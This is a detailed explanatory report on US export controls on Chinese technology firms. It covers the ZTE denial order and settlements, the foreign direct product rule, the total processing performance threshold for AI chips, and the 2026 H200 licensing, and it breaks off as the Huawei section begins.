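# US Export Controls and Sanctions on ZTE, Huawei and Other Chinese Technology Firms, and Their Effect on AI Supply Chains

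## How US controls on Chinese firms work and what AI hardware depends on

US export controls on Chinese technology firms limit what those firms may obtain from the United States, and which foreign goods made with American technology they may obtain from anyone else. The United States has long applied such rules to commercial goods with military uses. Since 2016 it has applied them to individual Chinese companies, beginning with ZTE and Huawei, China's two largest makers of telecommunications equipment. Since October 2022 it has also restricted whole classes of product: the processors that train and run AI models (AI chips), the machines that make these chips and, later, the fast memory placed beside the chips. On 19 November 2026 it extended the controls to computing power that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

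Most US measures against Chinese technology firms are legally export controls, although news reports tend to call them all "sanctions". A sanction in the narrow sense is a Treasury Department order that freezes assets or cuts off access to American finance. The measures that have mattered most for AI hardware come from the Commerce Department and restrict what others may sell to a Chinese firm. A company under export controls can keep its bank accounts and go on selling its products, but it loses inputs, and how much that hurts depends on whether anyone else makes them.

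### The statute and the licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commercial goods, software and technology that can also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS also chairs an interagency process that includes the Defense, State and Energy departments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). The regulations include a control list that describes goods by their technical characteristics, under codes such as 3A090 for AI chips. Ordinary goods that match no entry on the list can still fall under the EAR, in a residual category called EAR99. Most of these need no licence unless the buyer or intended use raises concerns.

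For a long time these rules had a weak legal basis. According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, the 1979 statute behind them had been defunct for most of two decades, and presidents kept the EAR in force by renewing an emergency declaration every year. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), signed on 13 August 2018, gave the controls permanent statutory authority, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Export Control Reform Act Paves the Way for Tighter Controls*. ECRA also lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue a final rule without first publishing a proposal and taking comments, which partly explains how quickly the law has changed since. When companies complained about the sudden start of the October 2022 chip rules, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' warning would have given Chinese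 buyers time to stockpile parts and acquire key machines.

Under the EAR, an "export" can be a shipment from the United States, the sending of software code abroad, or the transfer of a controlled item between foreign countries or between owners within one. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS took the position in a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, and again in 2014, that renting out a computer did not count. The rule of November 2026 narrows this gap by requiring a licence for chips, wherever they are going, if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. It does not declare the rental itself an export.

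How close a licence requirement comes to a ban depends on the review policy that BIS attaches to it. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it, while case-by-case review has no default answer. Controls can also be looser in practice than on paper. Most items on the control list needed a licence for China, but the Congressional Research Service found that BIS had until recently waived the requirement for many goods going to civilian users there, in industries including aerospace and semiconductors.

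The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows how much the default matters. On 15 January 2026, BIS moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though the chip still needed a licence. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay deliveries to US customers and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect refusal.

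The milder policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chips that reach China through a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do chips for a Chinese company's offices or data centres elsewhere. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity. "D:5" is the EAR's label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

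### Five instruments and what each forbids

The denial order is the harshest instrument in the EAR. It bars a named company from any dealing in goods subject to the regulations, and bars everyone else from supplying it with them. BIS normally uses it to punish a proven or admitted violation. The order that stopped ZTE in April 2018 covered even common, off-the-shelf components and commercial software, according to Wiley Rein's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), and was to run for seven years.

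A firm can be placed on the Entity List without having violated any rule. The Congressional Research Service describes the list as naming persons involved, or potentially involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed firm most or all items subject to the EAR, and BIS sets a policy for reviewing applications to sell to that firm. BIS can license some products and refuse others, and can later change its decisions without amending the list. Americans may still buy from a listed firm. Because the list names legal entities individually, the treatment of subsidiaries became a separate issue.

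The EAR also cover some goods made outside the United States; otherwise, neither instrument would do much against a firm that buys its chips in Taiwan. A foreign product falls under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, generally a quarter, but chips rarely contain that much. The foreign direct product rule applies instead on the basis of how a product was made. Suppose a Chinese company designs a chip and orders it from a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, in Taiwan. The chip contains no American components and never passes through the United States. If the foundry uses specified kinds of American software or machines, the chip still falls under the EAR, and the foundry needs a BIS licence to deliver it to a destination or customer that the rule covers. A foundry that delivers without one risks penalties and the loss of its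 supply of American machines. The rule itself determines only whether US law applies; a second provision, such as an Entity List entry, imposes the restriction.

BIS used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020 and wrote a version for AI chips in 2022. The AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing scheme for chip sales that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, extended the AI chip version to destinations worldwide. BIS formally rescinded most of that scheme in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the AI chip version still applies to destinations worldwide.

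Treasury financial sanctions restrict money and property. When the Treasury puts a company on its main blacklist, Americans must freeze any of its assets they hold and may have almost no dealings with it. Banks outside the United States usually avoid the company too, because dollar payments tend to pass through New York. The Treasury has blacklisted some smaller Chinese suppliers, such as firms it accused of helping Iranian or Russian weapons programmes. Blacklisting is far broader than an Entity List entry, and it was not among the measures that reshaped chip supply for ZTE, Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC.

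The last group of measures restricts what Americans may buy from Chinese firms or invest in them. The Pentagon's Section 1260H list names companies that it considers linked to China's military. A listing does not by itself bar exports to them, but a later law bars the Defense Department from contracting with listed companies from 30 June 2026. A separate Treasury list bars Americans from trading the securities of certain Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC. A 2018 law stops federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and since late 2022 the Federal Communications Commission has refused to authorise new models for sale. These measures deprive a firm of customers and capital and damage its reputation, but they do not restrict its own purchases, including chips. A headline that a company has been "blacklisted" can refer to any of them.

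### One AI chip from design to data centre

This section follows Nvidia's H200 chip, because most of the later disputes concern it or related chips. Engineers at Nvidia, in California, lay out its tens of billions of transistors with design software, which simulates the circuit and checks that a factory can make it. Three suppliers dominate the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the American-based software arm of Germany's Siemens. Chinese vendors cover parts of the work, and their tools are weakest for the most advanced chips. Chip design itself has more competitors. Nvidia leads by a wide margin, but AMD sells rival processors, Google and Amazon design their own, and China has capable designers in Huawei and Cambricon. Customers stay with Nvidia as much for the software written for its chips as for the chips themselves.

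Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its chip designs to TSMC in Taiwan, the foundry that makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other companies that manufacture at a comparable level. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, is behind all three. Moving a design to another foundry requires long and costly rework, so companies can't switch quickly even when a substitute exists.

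The foundry in turn depends on its machines. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit on a silicon wafer, layer after layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. ASML also makes the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as do Nikon and Canon of Japan. Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films, etch them away and look for defects. Major suppliers of these machines include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. A production line needs all these steps, and hardly any advanced factory runs without American equipment. This dependence allows the United States to use the foreign direct product rule to restrict companies outside its borders, such as TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers.

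High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes from other factories, consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed right beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all of it. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H200 has the same processor die as the older H100 but six stacks of a newer type of HBM instead of five. Because HBM is so characteristic of AI chips, foundries have to check the designs they receive for it as a warning sign of an attempt to evade the controls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this check works poorly for general-purpose processors, which rarely use HBM.

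Few factories make HBM, so using it in chips for one customer can leave less for others. The Institute for Progress calculated that supplying 100,000 H200s to China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because each H200 uses six stacks of HBM and each B200 uses eight. The institute states that it assumes memory makers cannot raise output at all, so the figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

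A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin base with very dense wiring. HBM cannot be used without this step. TSMC also does much of this work, and its packaging capacity has at times limited the supply of AI chips as much as chip factory capacity has. Specialist packaging firms in Taiwan and elsewhere do some of it. BIS requires both foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced chip from a designer it has not approved is a controlled AI chip. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule left fewer ways to rebut this presumption.

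The later stages of the supply chain involve many more companies. Assemblers build the finished chips into servers, typically eight to a machine. Many assemblers are Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, and others are American, such as Dell and Supermicro. The servers go to data centres. The large American cloud companies own many of these, but anyone with money, land and electricity can build one. EUV machines come from a single supplier, whereas a Chinese firm can find plenty of server dealers and data centres, so regulators have to track goods through many companies. In November 2026 BIS cited the risk of diversion when it extended the licence requirement for AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies there.

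### Total processing performance

To control AI chips as a class, BIS needed a number that separates them from ordinary processors. Since 2023 the main one has been total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. Manufacturers count it as two operations, hence the factor of 2, so in practice one can take the speed on the datasheet and multiply it by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, the level at which the 2023 rule controls a chip whatever its size. So has a chip that does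 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

The table applies the formula to the H200 and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to stay under the limits.

| | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 989.4 | 148 |
| TPP from 16-bit speed | 15,830 | 2,368 |
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 1,978.9 | 296 |
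| TPP from 8-bit speed | 15,831 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The first column differs from NVIDIA's own data because NVIDIA lists speeds with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips entries that are zero. For the H100, which has the same processor as the H200, NVIDIA lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as high. Glenn Lockwood's hardware notes give both values, 989.4 and 1,978.9. Using the higher one by mistake would put the H200's TPP above 31,000 and make the chip appear ineligible for case-by-case review, which has a ceiling of 21,000.

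The H20's specifications are harder to verify. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer could find no official datasheet, and a reply referred them to the sales team. The speeds in the table come from a trade press article, Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* cites the same TPP of 2,368 from a report by the brokerage Bernstein, and gives 15,840 for the H200, which differs only by rounding. The H200's TPP is about 6.7 times the H20's, consistent with the "over six times" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

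How far a chip exceeds "the threshold" depends on which of several thresholds is used. The Institute for Progress puts the H200 at almost ten times the limit, which fits the lower threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600, for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The H200 is a little over three times the 4,800 threshold. The November 2026 rule applies TPP to whole data centres and sets the threshold for "significant" computing at 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s.

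TPP's main weakness as a measure of usefulness is that it leaves out memory. When a chip is running a trained model rather than training one, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The January 2026 rule therefore also sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth, at 6.5 terabytes per second.

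### The stated aims

The first aim in these cases was to enforce US sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and it was unrelated to AI. In March 2017 ZTE settled charges that it had illegally shipped American goods to both countries.

Human rights became a reason for the controls in October 2019, when BIS put Chinese surveillance and AI companies on the Entity List over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), concern over Xinjiang had led to tighter scrutiny of surveillance technology exports in general.

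Military use is the oldest reason for export controls, and in October 2022 it became the official reason for controlling AI chips. BIS said then that it wanted to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. According to its 2023 rule, advanced chips are used to train AI models that can improve the design and use of advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance systems. Because this reasoning applies to any buyer, controls on the chips themselves largely abandon the earlier practice of distinguishing civilian buyers from military ones.

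Keeping a lead in AI became a separate aim later. ECRA stated in 2018 that national security requires American leadership in science and technology, but it did not single out AI. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sought to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. A year later, BIS justified relaxing the policy on the H200 by citing the national security benefits of US leadership in AI. Officials have thus used the same aim to justify both tightening and loosening controls, depending on whether they think the lead comes from denying China chips or from selling them to it. The bureau's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says in one sentence that the United States wants the world to adopt its technology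 and wants to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten its security. BIS added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

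## ZTE, stopped by a ban on US parts in 2018 and licensed to buy AI chips in 2026

The ZTE case began as a criminal investigation into smuggling. The company, founded in Shenzhen in 1985, sold network equipment and cheap smartphones in many countries, including the United States. It could buy American chips and parts as freely as any other foreign manufacturer, but it broke the law by sending some of them to prohibited destinations.

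### Iran, North Korea and the cover-up

In early 2010 ZTE bid for two projects to build mobile and landline networks in Iran. Each contract was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and both networks needed American components that US law prohibited sending to Iran without a licence. According to the Justice Department's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million* (2017), ZTE tried to get around the law by taking control of a small firm, Beijing 8 Star, and making it a party to the contracts. ZTE planned to use it as an "isolation company" that would buy the embargoed parts, to keep ZTE's name off them. But the firm had no trading history and little reputation, and in the end ZTE bought and shipped the parts itself. It packed them with its own products and left them off the customs declarations, but included them on the packing lists inside the containers.

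In September 2011 four senior ZTE managers signed a memo proposing more isolation companies for embargoed countries. Reuters exposed the Iranian business in March 2012, and ZTE stopped sending new American equipment. By November 2013 it had resumed the shipments through a new intermediary, and it continued them until January 2016, while a US grand jury was investigating. Over six years ZTE sent about $32 million worth of American goods to Iran without licences. It later admitted 380 violations of the EAR, 283 of which were shipments of controlled equipment to North Korea.

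Concealing its sales to Iran did ZTE more harm with the US authorities than the sales themselves. ZTE told its American lawyers that the Iranian trade had ended, and the lawyers believed this and repeated it to prosecutors. When the lawyers hired forensic accountants to examine the company's records, ZTE set up a team of about 13 people to delete all information about the later Iranian sales from its databases. An automatic function deleted the team's emails every night. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000, according to the order BIS published in the Federal Register (2018).

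### The listing of 2016 and the first settlement

On 8 March 2016 BIS put ZTE, its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun and two firms involved in the Iranian trade on the Entity List. American suppliers then needed a licence for everything they sold to ZTE, and BIS intended to refuse applications. BIS also published two internal ZTE documents, one of which described the methods of a rival code-named F7, whose details matched Huawei's.

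The interruption was short because on 24 March BIS issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers go on shipping to ZTE and ZTE Kangxun. It renewed the licence several times over the following year, on condition that ZTE cooperated. The threat still changed ZTE's behaviour. The *Federal Register* order dates the data-wiping team's work to January to March 2016, and ZTE's first corrections of its false statements to 6 April, four weeks after the listing. The Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty* (2017) reports that the supply cutoff got the company to negotiate. A criminal investigation had been running for about four years by then without getting ZTE to do so.

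In March 2017 ZTE settled with three US government agencies and pleaded guilty to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement. The penalty comprised about $430 million in criminal fines and forfeitures, $101 million to the Treasury's sanctions office and $661 million to BIS, according to *ZTE Agrees to Pay up to $1.19 Billion for Violating U.S. Sanctions* (2017). BIS suspended $300 million of its share, so ZTE paid $892 million, nearly 28 times the value of the goods it had sent to Iran. Ed Kinkeade, a federal judge in Texas, accepted the plea and put the company on three years' probation under an independent monitor, according to the Justice Department.

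BIS then took ZTE off the Entity List but kept the option of a harsher penalty. ZTE had agreed to a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended for as long as the company kept to the terms, including a requirement to answer any question from BIS truthfully.

### Thirty-nine employees

On 2 February 2018, BIS asked ZTE what each of 39 employees and officials was doing and what ZTE had paid them. These were the people covered by two earlier letters from ZTE. In the first, sent on 30 November 2016 during the negotiations, ZTE described how it was disciplining staff involved in the Iranian scheme. In the second, sent on 20 July 2017, it confirmed that the measures against nine named people were in place.

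On 6 March ZTE's lawyers admitted by telephone that the letters contained false statements. The company had promised to reprimand the employees involved in writing and cut their 2016 bonuses by 30 to 50%. It sent no reprimands until about a month after BIS asked, and all but one of the employees had received their bonus. Some of them had signed the memo on evading US controls or belonged to the team that wiped the data. The order does not concern the four senior officials whose dismissal was part of the guilty plea, a distinction that many news reports left out.

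ZTE's lawyers argued that planning the lie would have made no sense, because the company would have risked a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. ZTE asked BIS to wait for an internal investigation. Richard Majauskas, the acting assistant secretary who signed the order, replied that ZTE had behaved irrationally throughout, since it had broken the law while knowing that investigators were watching. He also considered the milder remedy of collecting the suspended $300 million, but concluded that it was unlikely to reform the company when $892 million in penalties had not made it truthful.

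He activated the denial order on 15 April 2018, to run until 13 March 2025. In a statement by the Commerce Department (2018), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said more bluntly that ZTE had rewarded its staff when it should have reprimanded them. The immediate cause of the ban was therefore ZTE's treatment of its staff, not a new shipment to Iran. Neither the order nor Ross's statement accused ZTE of spying or of helping China's army.

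### Why the company stopped within weeks

On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its main operating activities had stopped. The company had about 75,000 employees and more than 100 billion yuan in yearly revenue. It lacked parts, but said it still had enough cash to pay its debts.

Reuters reported at the time that American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's equipment. Many of its phones ran on Qualcomm processors, and all those sold abroad as ordinary Android phones needed apps licensed from Google. Its mobile base stations used programmable chips from Xilinx and Intel, and chips from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices that convert radio signals into digital data and back. Its long-distance fibre networks used optical parts from several small American firms. One of these, Acacia Communications, had earned about 30%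 of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, and its shares fell by more than a third in one day. Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018) noted that ZTE's customers and suppliers were broadly affected within the first week.

A share of 25 to 30% understates ZTE's dependence on US parts, because a base station cannot be sold if it lacks even one converter. Chinese firms made no equivalent of the best converters, programmable chips or optical parts. ZTE had its own chip design subsidiary, Sanechips, but it designed processors for network equipment and relied on American design software and outside foundries. Phone processors were easier to replace, since MediaTek of Taiwan sold suitable ones. However, Taiwan's trade authorities first made MediaTek apply for a permit, and a phone designed around a Qualcomm chip needs a new circuit board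 and new software to use a different one.

ZTE could make little use of its stockpiles because the BIS denial order barred it from using, storing, selling or transporting items subject to the EAR that had been exported from the United States. The order also barred others from acquiring such items from ZTE, so selling a base station built from old stock would have put both ZTE and its customer at risk of violating the order. A company on the Entity List, by contrast, can keep using the American parts it already has.

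Steptoe's *ZTE Denial Order Imposed* (2018) explains that the ban also barred anyone from using an item subject to the EAR to install, maintain, repair or test ZTE's equipment, even if the equipment itself was not subject to the EAR. Telephone companies buy networks expecting the maker to maintain them for a decade or more, so a long ban threatened sales ZTE had already made as well as future ones. Some customers began to leave, including Telstra in Australia, which stopped selling ZTE's phones.

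BIS did all this without the foreign direct product rule. ZTE depended on parts it bought directly from American companies, so a ban on those was enough.

Trading in ZTE's shares stopped on 17 April. When it resumed on 13 June, the Hong Kong shares fell by about 40% in a day. The company reported a net loss of 7.0 billion yuan for 2018, after a profit of 4.6 billion in 2017, and its revenue fell by 21%, to 85.5 billion yuan. The billion-dollar fine described below accounts for most of the loss. Without the fine, ZTE would have roughly broken even instead of earning its usual profit, which suggests that the ban itself cost about 5 billion yuan that year. ZTE was profitable again in 2019, but its revenue did not pass the 2017 level until 2021.

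### How the ban ended

On 13 May 2018 President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business fast, that China was losing too many jobs, and that he had told the Commerce Department to get it done. The next day he linked ZTE to the trade agreement he was negotiating with China and to his personal relationship with Xi. He also noted that the company bought many of its parts from American firms.

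ZTE and BIS signed a new settlement on 7 June. The table compares it with the first.

| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | $892 million, to three agencies | A further $1 billion, to the Commerce Department |
| Held over the company | $300 million, suspended | $400 million, in escrow at a US bank |
| Suspended denial order | Seven years | Ten years |
| Oversight | Court monitor for three years | Also a coordinator chosen by BIS, for ten years |
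| Management | Four senior officials dismissed | Both boards replaced and all senior vice presidents and above removed |

Some accounts put ZTE's total penalty at $2.3 billion, but that includes $400 million held in escrow. ZTE paid about $1.9 billion. The $400 million stays in escrow until June 2028, when the obligation to pay it lapses if ZTE has kept to the terms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) gave the agency unusual powers inside a foreign company in which Chinese state firms held a large stake. The compliance coordinator reports equally to BIS and ZTE's management, has access to all staff and records that bear on export compliance, and works with at least six assistants whom ZTE pays. ZTE had to identify all Chinese government ownership in detail and publish the export classification of every item it sells that falls under the EAR. US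 officials may check in China where American goods have ended up, outside the arrangement with the Chinese commerce ministry that normally governs such visits. ZTE also gave up any right to appeal if BIS reinstates the ban.

In early July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed ZTE to service existing networks and phones for a month. ZTE paid the $1 billion and then the escrow deposit, and BIS lifted the ban on 13 July with its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). The seven-year order had been in force for 89 days.

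Senators of both parties, including the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen, attached an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have restored the penalties on ZTE. The Senate passed the bill on 18 June by 85 votes to 10. The White House lobbied against the amendment, and the negotiators who merged the Senate and House versions dropped it in July but kept a ban on federal purchases of equipment from ZTE and Huawei. Trump signed the bill, which also contained the Export Control Reform Act, on 13 August.

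### Leverage or a bargain

When the Commerce Department announced the end of the ban, it presented the outcome as a victory for enforcement, calling the penalties the harshest and the compliance measures the strictest ever imposed in such a case. Ross relied on the suspended order, the money in escrow and a compliance team that answered to his department to keep ZTE honest. On this view, the ban worked. ZTE had lied to investigators for years, but it could not operate without American parts, so within a few weeks it accepted American inspectors and dismissed its entire leadership.

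Critics in Congress thought the president had traded away a law enforcement decision, and Trump's own messages were good evidence for this. John Bolton, the national security adviser at the time, later wrote in his 2020 memoir *The Room Where It Happened* that Xi told Trump by telephone that he would owe him a favour if the United States eased the penalties, and that Trump replied that he was doing it because of Xi. Bolton had fallen out with Trump by then, but his account matches what Trump had said in public.

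The April order is also evidence against the official version. In it, Majauskas had ruled out another fine as useless and found ZTE unable or unwilling to be a trustworthy recipient of American goods. Eight weeks later BIS settled for another fine. The June agreement withdrew none of the April findings, and ZTE admitted them all again in it. The coordinator and the new management made the June terms tougher than those of 2017 on every line of the table, but BIS could have demanded both and kept the ban in place until it saw some results.

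If the United States used the ban as a bargaining chip, it is hard to see what it gained. American tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods took effect on 6 July, a week before BIS lifted the ban, and China retaliated the same day. Later that month Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because the Chinese regulator had not approved it. The episode showed that the United States could stop a large Chinese manufacturer by cutting off its supply of parts, and Beijing learned that an American president might reverse such a decision if the Chinese leader asked him to.

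### The lesson drawn in China

ZTE's chairman, Yin Yimin, told reporters in Shenzhen on 20 April 2018 that the ban would put the company into a state of shock. He called it unfair to punish ZTE before its investigation was complete, and promised to spend more on research. Much of the Chinese discussion that followed was about what China could not make, with little attention to what ZTE had done.

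*Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, began a series on 19 April about technologies that the country had to import. The first article was about lithography machines. The second, on chips, had a headline calling ZTE's chip trouble China's heart trouble, a pun on the Chinese words for "chip" and "heart", which sound the same. By July the paper had published 35 articles, on subjects from aircraft engine housings to the steel in ball bearings. The paper popularised the phrase "stranglehold technologies" for goods that a foreign government could withhold to choke Chinese industry. Its editor, Liu Yadong, used the series to attack boasting in the Chinese press. In a June speech he complained that people had come to believe their own stories about how far Chinese technology had overtaken the rest of the world.

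Xi drew a similar conclusion. On 26 April he visited a memory chip factory in Wuhan and compared chips to the human heart, saying that a large body with a weak heart is not strong. On 28 May he told the country's leading scientists and engineers that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them, and would have to develop them itself.

This policy was older than the ban. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and published its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* in 2015. In 2017 it imported about $260 billion worth of chips, more than it spent on crude oil. The ban changed how Chinese companies saw the risk of relying on American chips. Until April 2018 they could treat these chips as a normal purchase and had little commercial reason to try weaker domestic products. After the ban they had to allow for the possibility that the supply would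 end overnight. Huawei had been building up stocks of American parts before its own listing in May 2019.

### ZTE after the ban

In October 2018 Judge Kinkeade ruled that ZTE's false statements about the 39 employees had also violated its criminal probation, and he extended the probation by two years. Near the end of the extended term, prosecutors charged a former ZTE research director with helping to bring Chinese nationals to the United States on visas for university research when they actually worked for the company. On 22 March 2022 Kinkeade found that ZTE had violated its probation again, but he imposed no further penalty and let the probation end. His decision did not affect ZTE's separate ten-year agreement with BIS.

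American news organisations reported in March 2020 that the Justice Department was also examining whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials to win contracts. In December 2025, Reuters reported that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to resolve bribery allegations involving South America and other regions. ZTE said at the time that it was in communication with the department. The conditions in the 2018 agreement cover export law, the earlier settlements, audits and record-keeping, and do not mention bribery. A bribery settlement alone would probably not bring back the denial order, but concealing relevant export records during the settlement process could.

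ZTE has meanwhile lost the American market to other restrictions. After the 2018 ban on federal purchases, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, stopped telephone companies from spending federal subsidies on ZTE's products in 2020. In November 2022 it stopped authorising new models, though importers could still bring in those it had already approved. *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FCC also banned the import and marketing of older equipment from ZTE, Huawei and three other Chinese manufacturers, starting in July. American businesses may keep using what they have already bought. Before the 2018 ban, ZTE had been among the four largest smartphone sellers in the United States.

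In China, ZTE has moved towards computing. It builds servers, including AI servers, and in 2025 it presented a chip it had designed to connect many AI chips in one large machine. In the first half of that year, its revenue from government and corporate customers, which includes the server business, more than doubled, while its sales to Chinese telephone companies shrank. ZTE needs AI chips for its AI servers, and it makes none that compare with Nvidia's.

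### The H200 licence

On 14 July 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Standard in Hong Kong, that ZTE Kangxun had received US permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Reuters cited documents and two people familiar with the matter. ZTE Kangxun is the subsidiary that BIS listed in 2016 and named alongside its parent in both the ban and the settlement of 2018. Ferreira (2026), in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*, added that the permission did not cover Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, and that Beijing would have the final say on imports. Neither ZTE nor Nvidia commented. The reports do not specify the number of chips, or whether ZTE wanted them for its own use or for servers to sell.

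There is no public evidence that ZTE has received any of the chips. Reuters found in May that none of the licensed Chinese buyers had taken delivery. On the day of the ZTE report, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that shipments had begun but "very few" H200s had gone to China, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report from August, the first identified recipients were ByteDance and Tencent, with about 10,000 chips each, and a few other technology firms might soon get similar shipments.

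That prospect had worsened by November. An estimated 600,000 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in mid-month because China had not approved imports at scale, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Some may be meant for ZTE, but nothing published links them to it. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public the licence records for Nvidia and AMD chips. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives approved quantities from those records for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, but none for ZTE. It also quotes an Nvidia spokesman saying the company had "since stopped shipping H200s to China". Unless ZTE received chips before then and no one reported it, it has so far received none under its licence.

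The licence still shows how far ZTE's legal position has changed. In May 2018 American companies could not sell it even an ordinary connector. Eight years later BIS was willing to let it buy a controlled AI chip, while another US agency was banning imports of its old routers. Chinese officials were also an obstacle to delivery, since they wanted companies to buy domestic chips, partly because of what had happened to ZTE.

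BIS also has more control over ZTE than over most other buyers. Under the 2018 agreement, it may revoke every export licence in which ZTE has an interest if it finds a violation. Until June 2028, it can also reactivate the denial order for a full ten years. ZTE plans to build its server business on American chips, which would make a new ban a more serious threat than it was when ZTE bought them for phones. Customers who rent or run AI servers would need repairs and replacements that nobody could legally provide with American parts.

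## Huawei, cut off from foreign chip factories in 2020

Huawei was a harder target than ZTE. In 2018 it was the world's largest maker of telephone network equipment, with more than eight times ZTE's revenue, and it competed with Apple for second place in smartphones. It also owned a strong chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, whose Kirin processors ran most of its better phones. HiSilicon had no factory, and TSMC made its most advanced chips. TSMC could continue to do so under the US measures of 2019, until those of 2020 ended the arrangement.

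### The listing of May 2019

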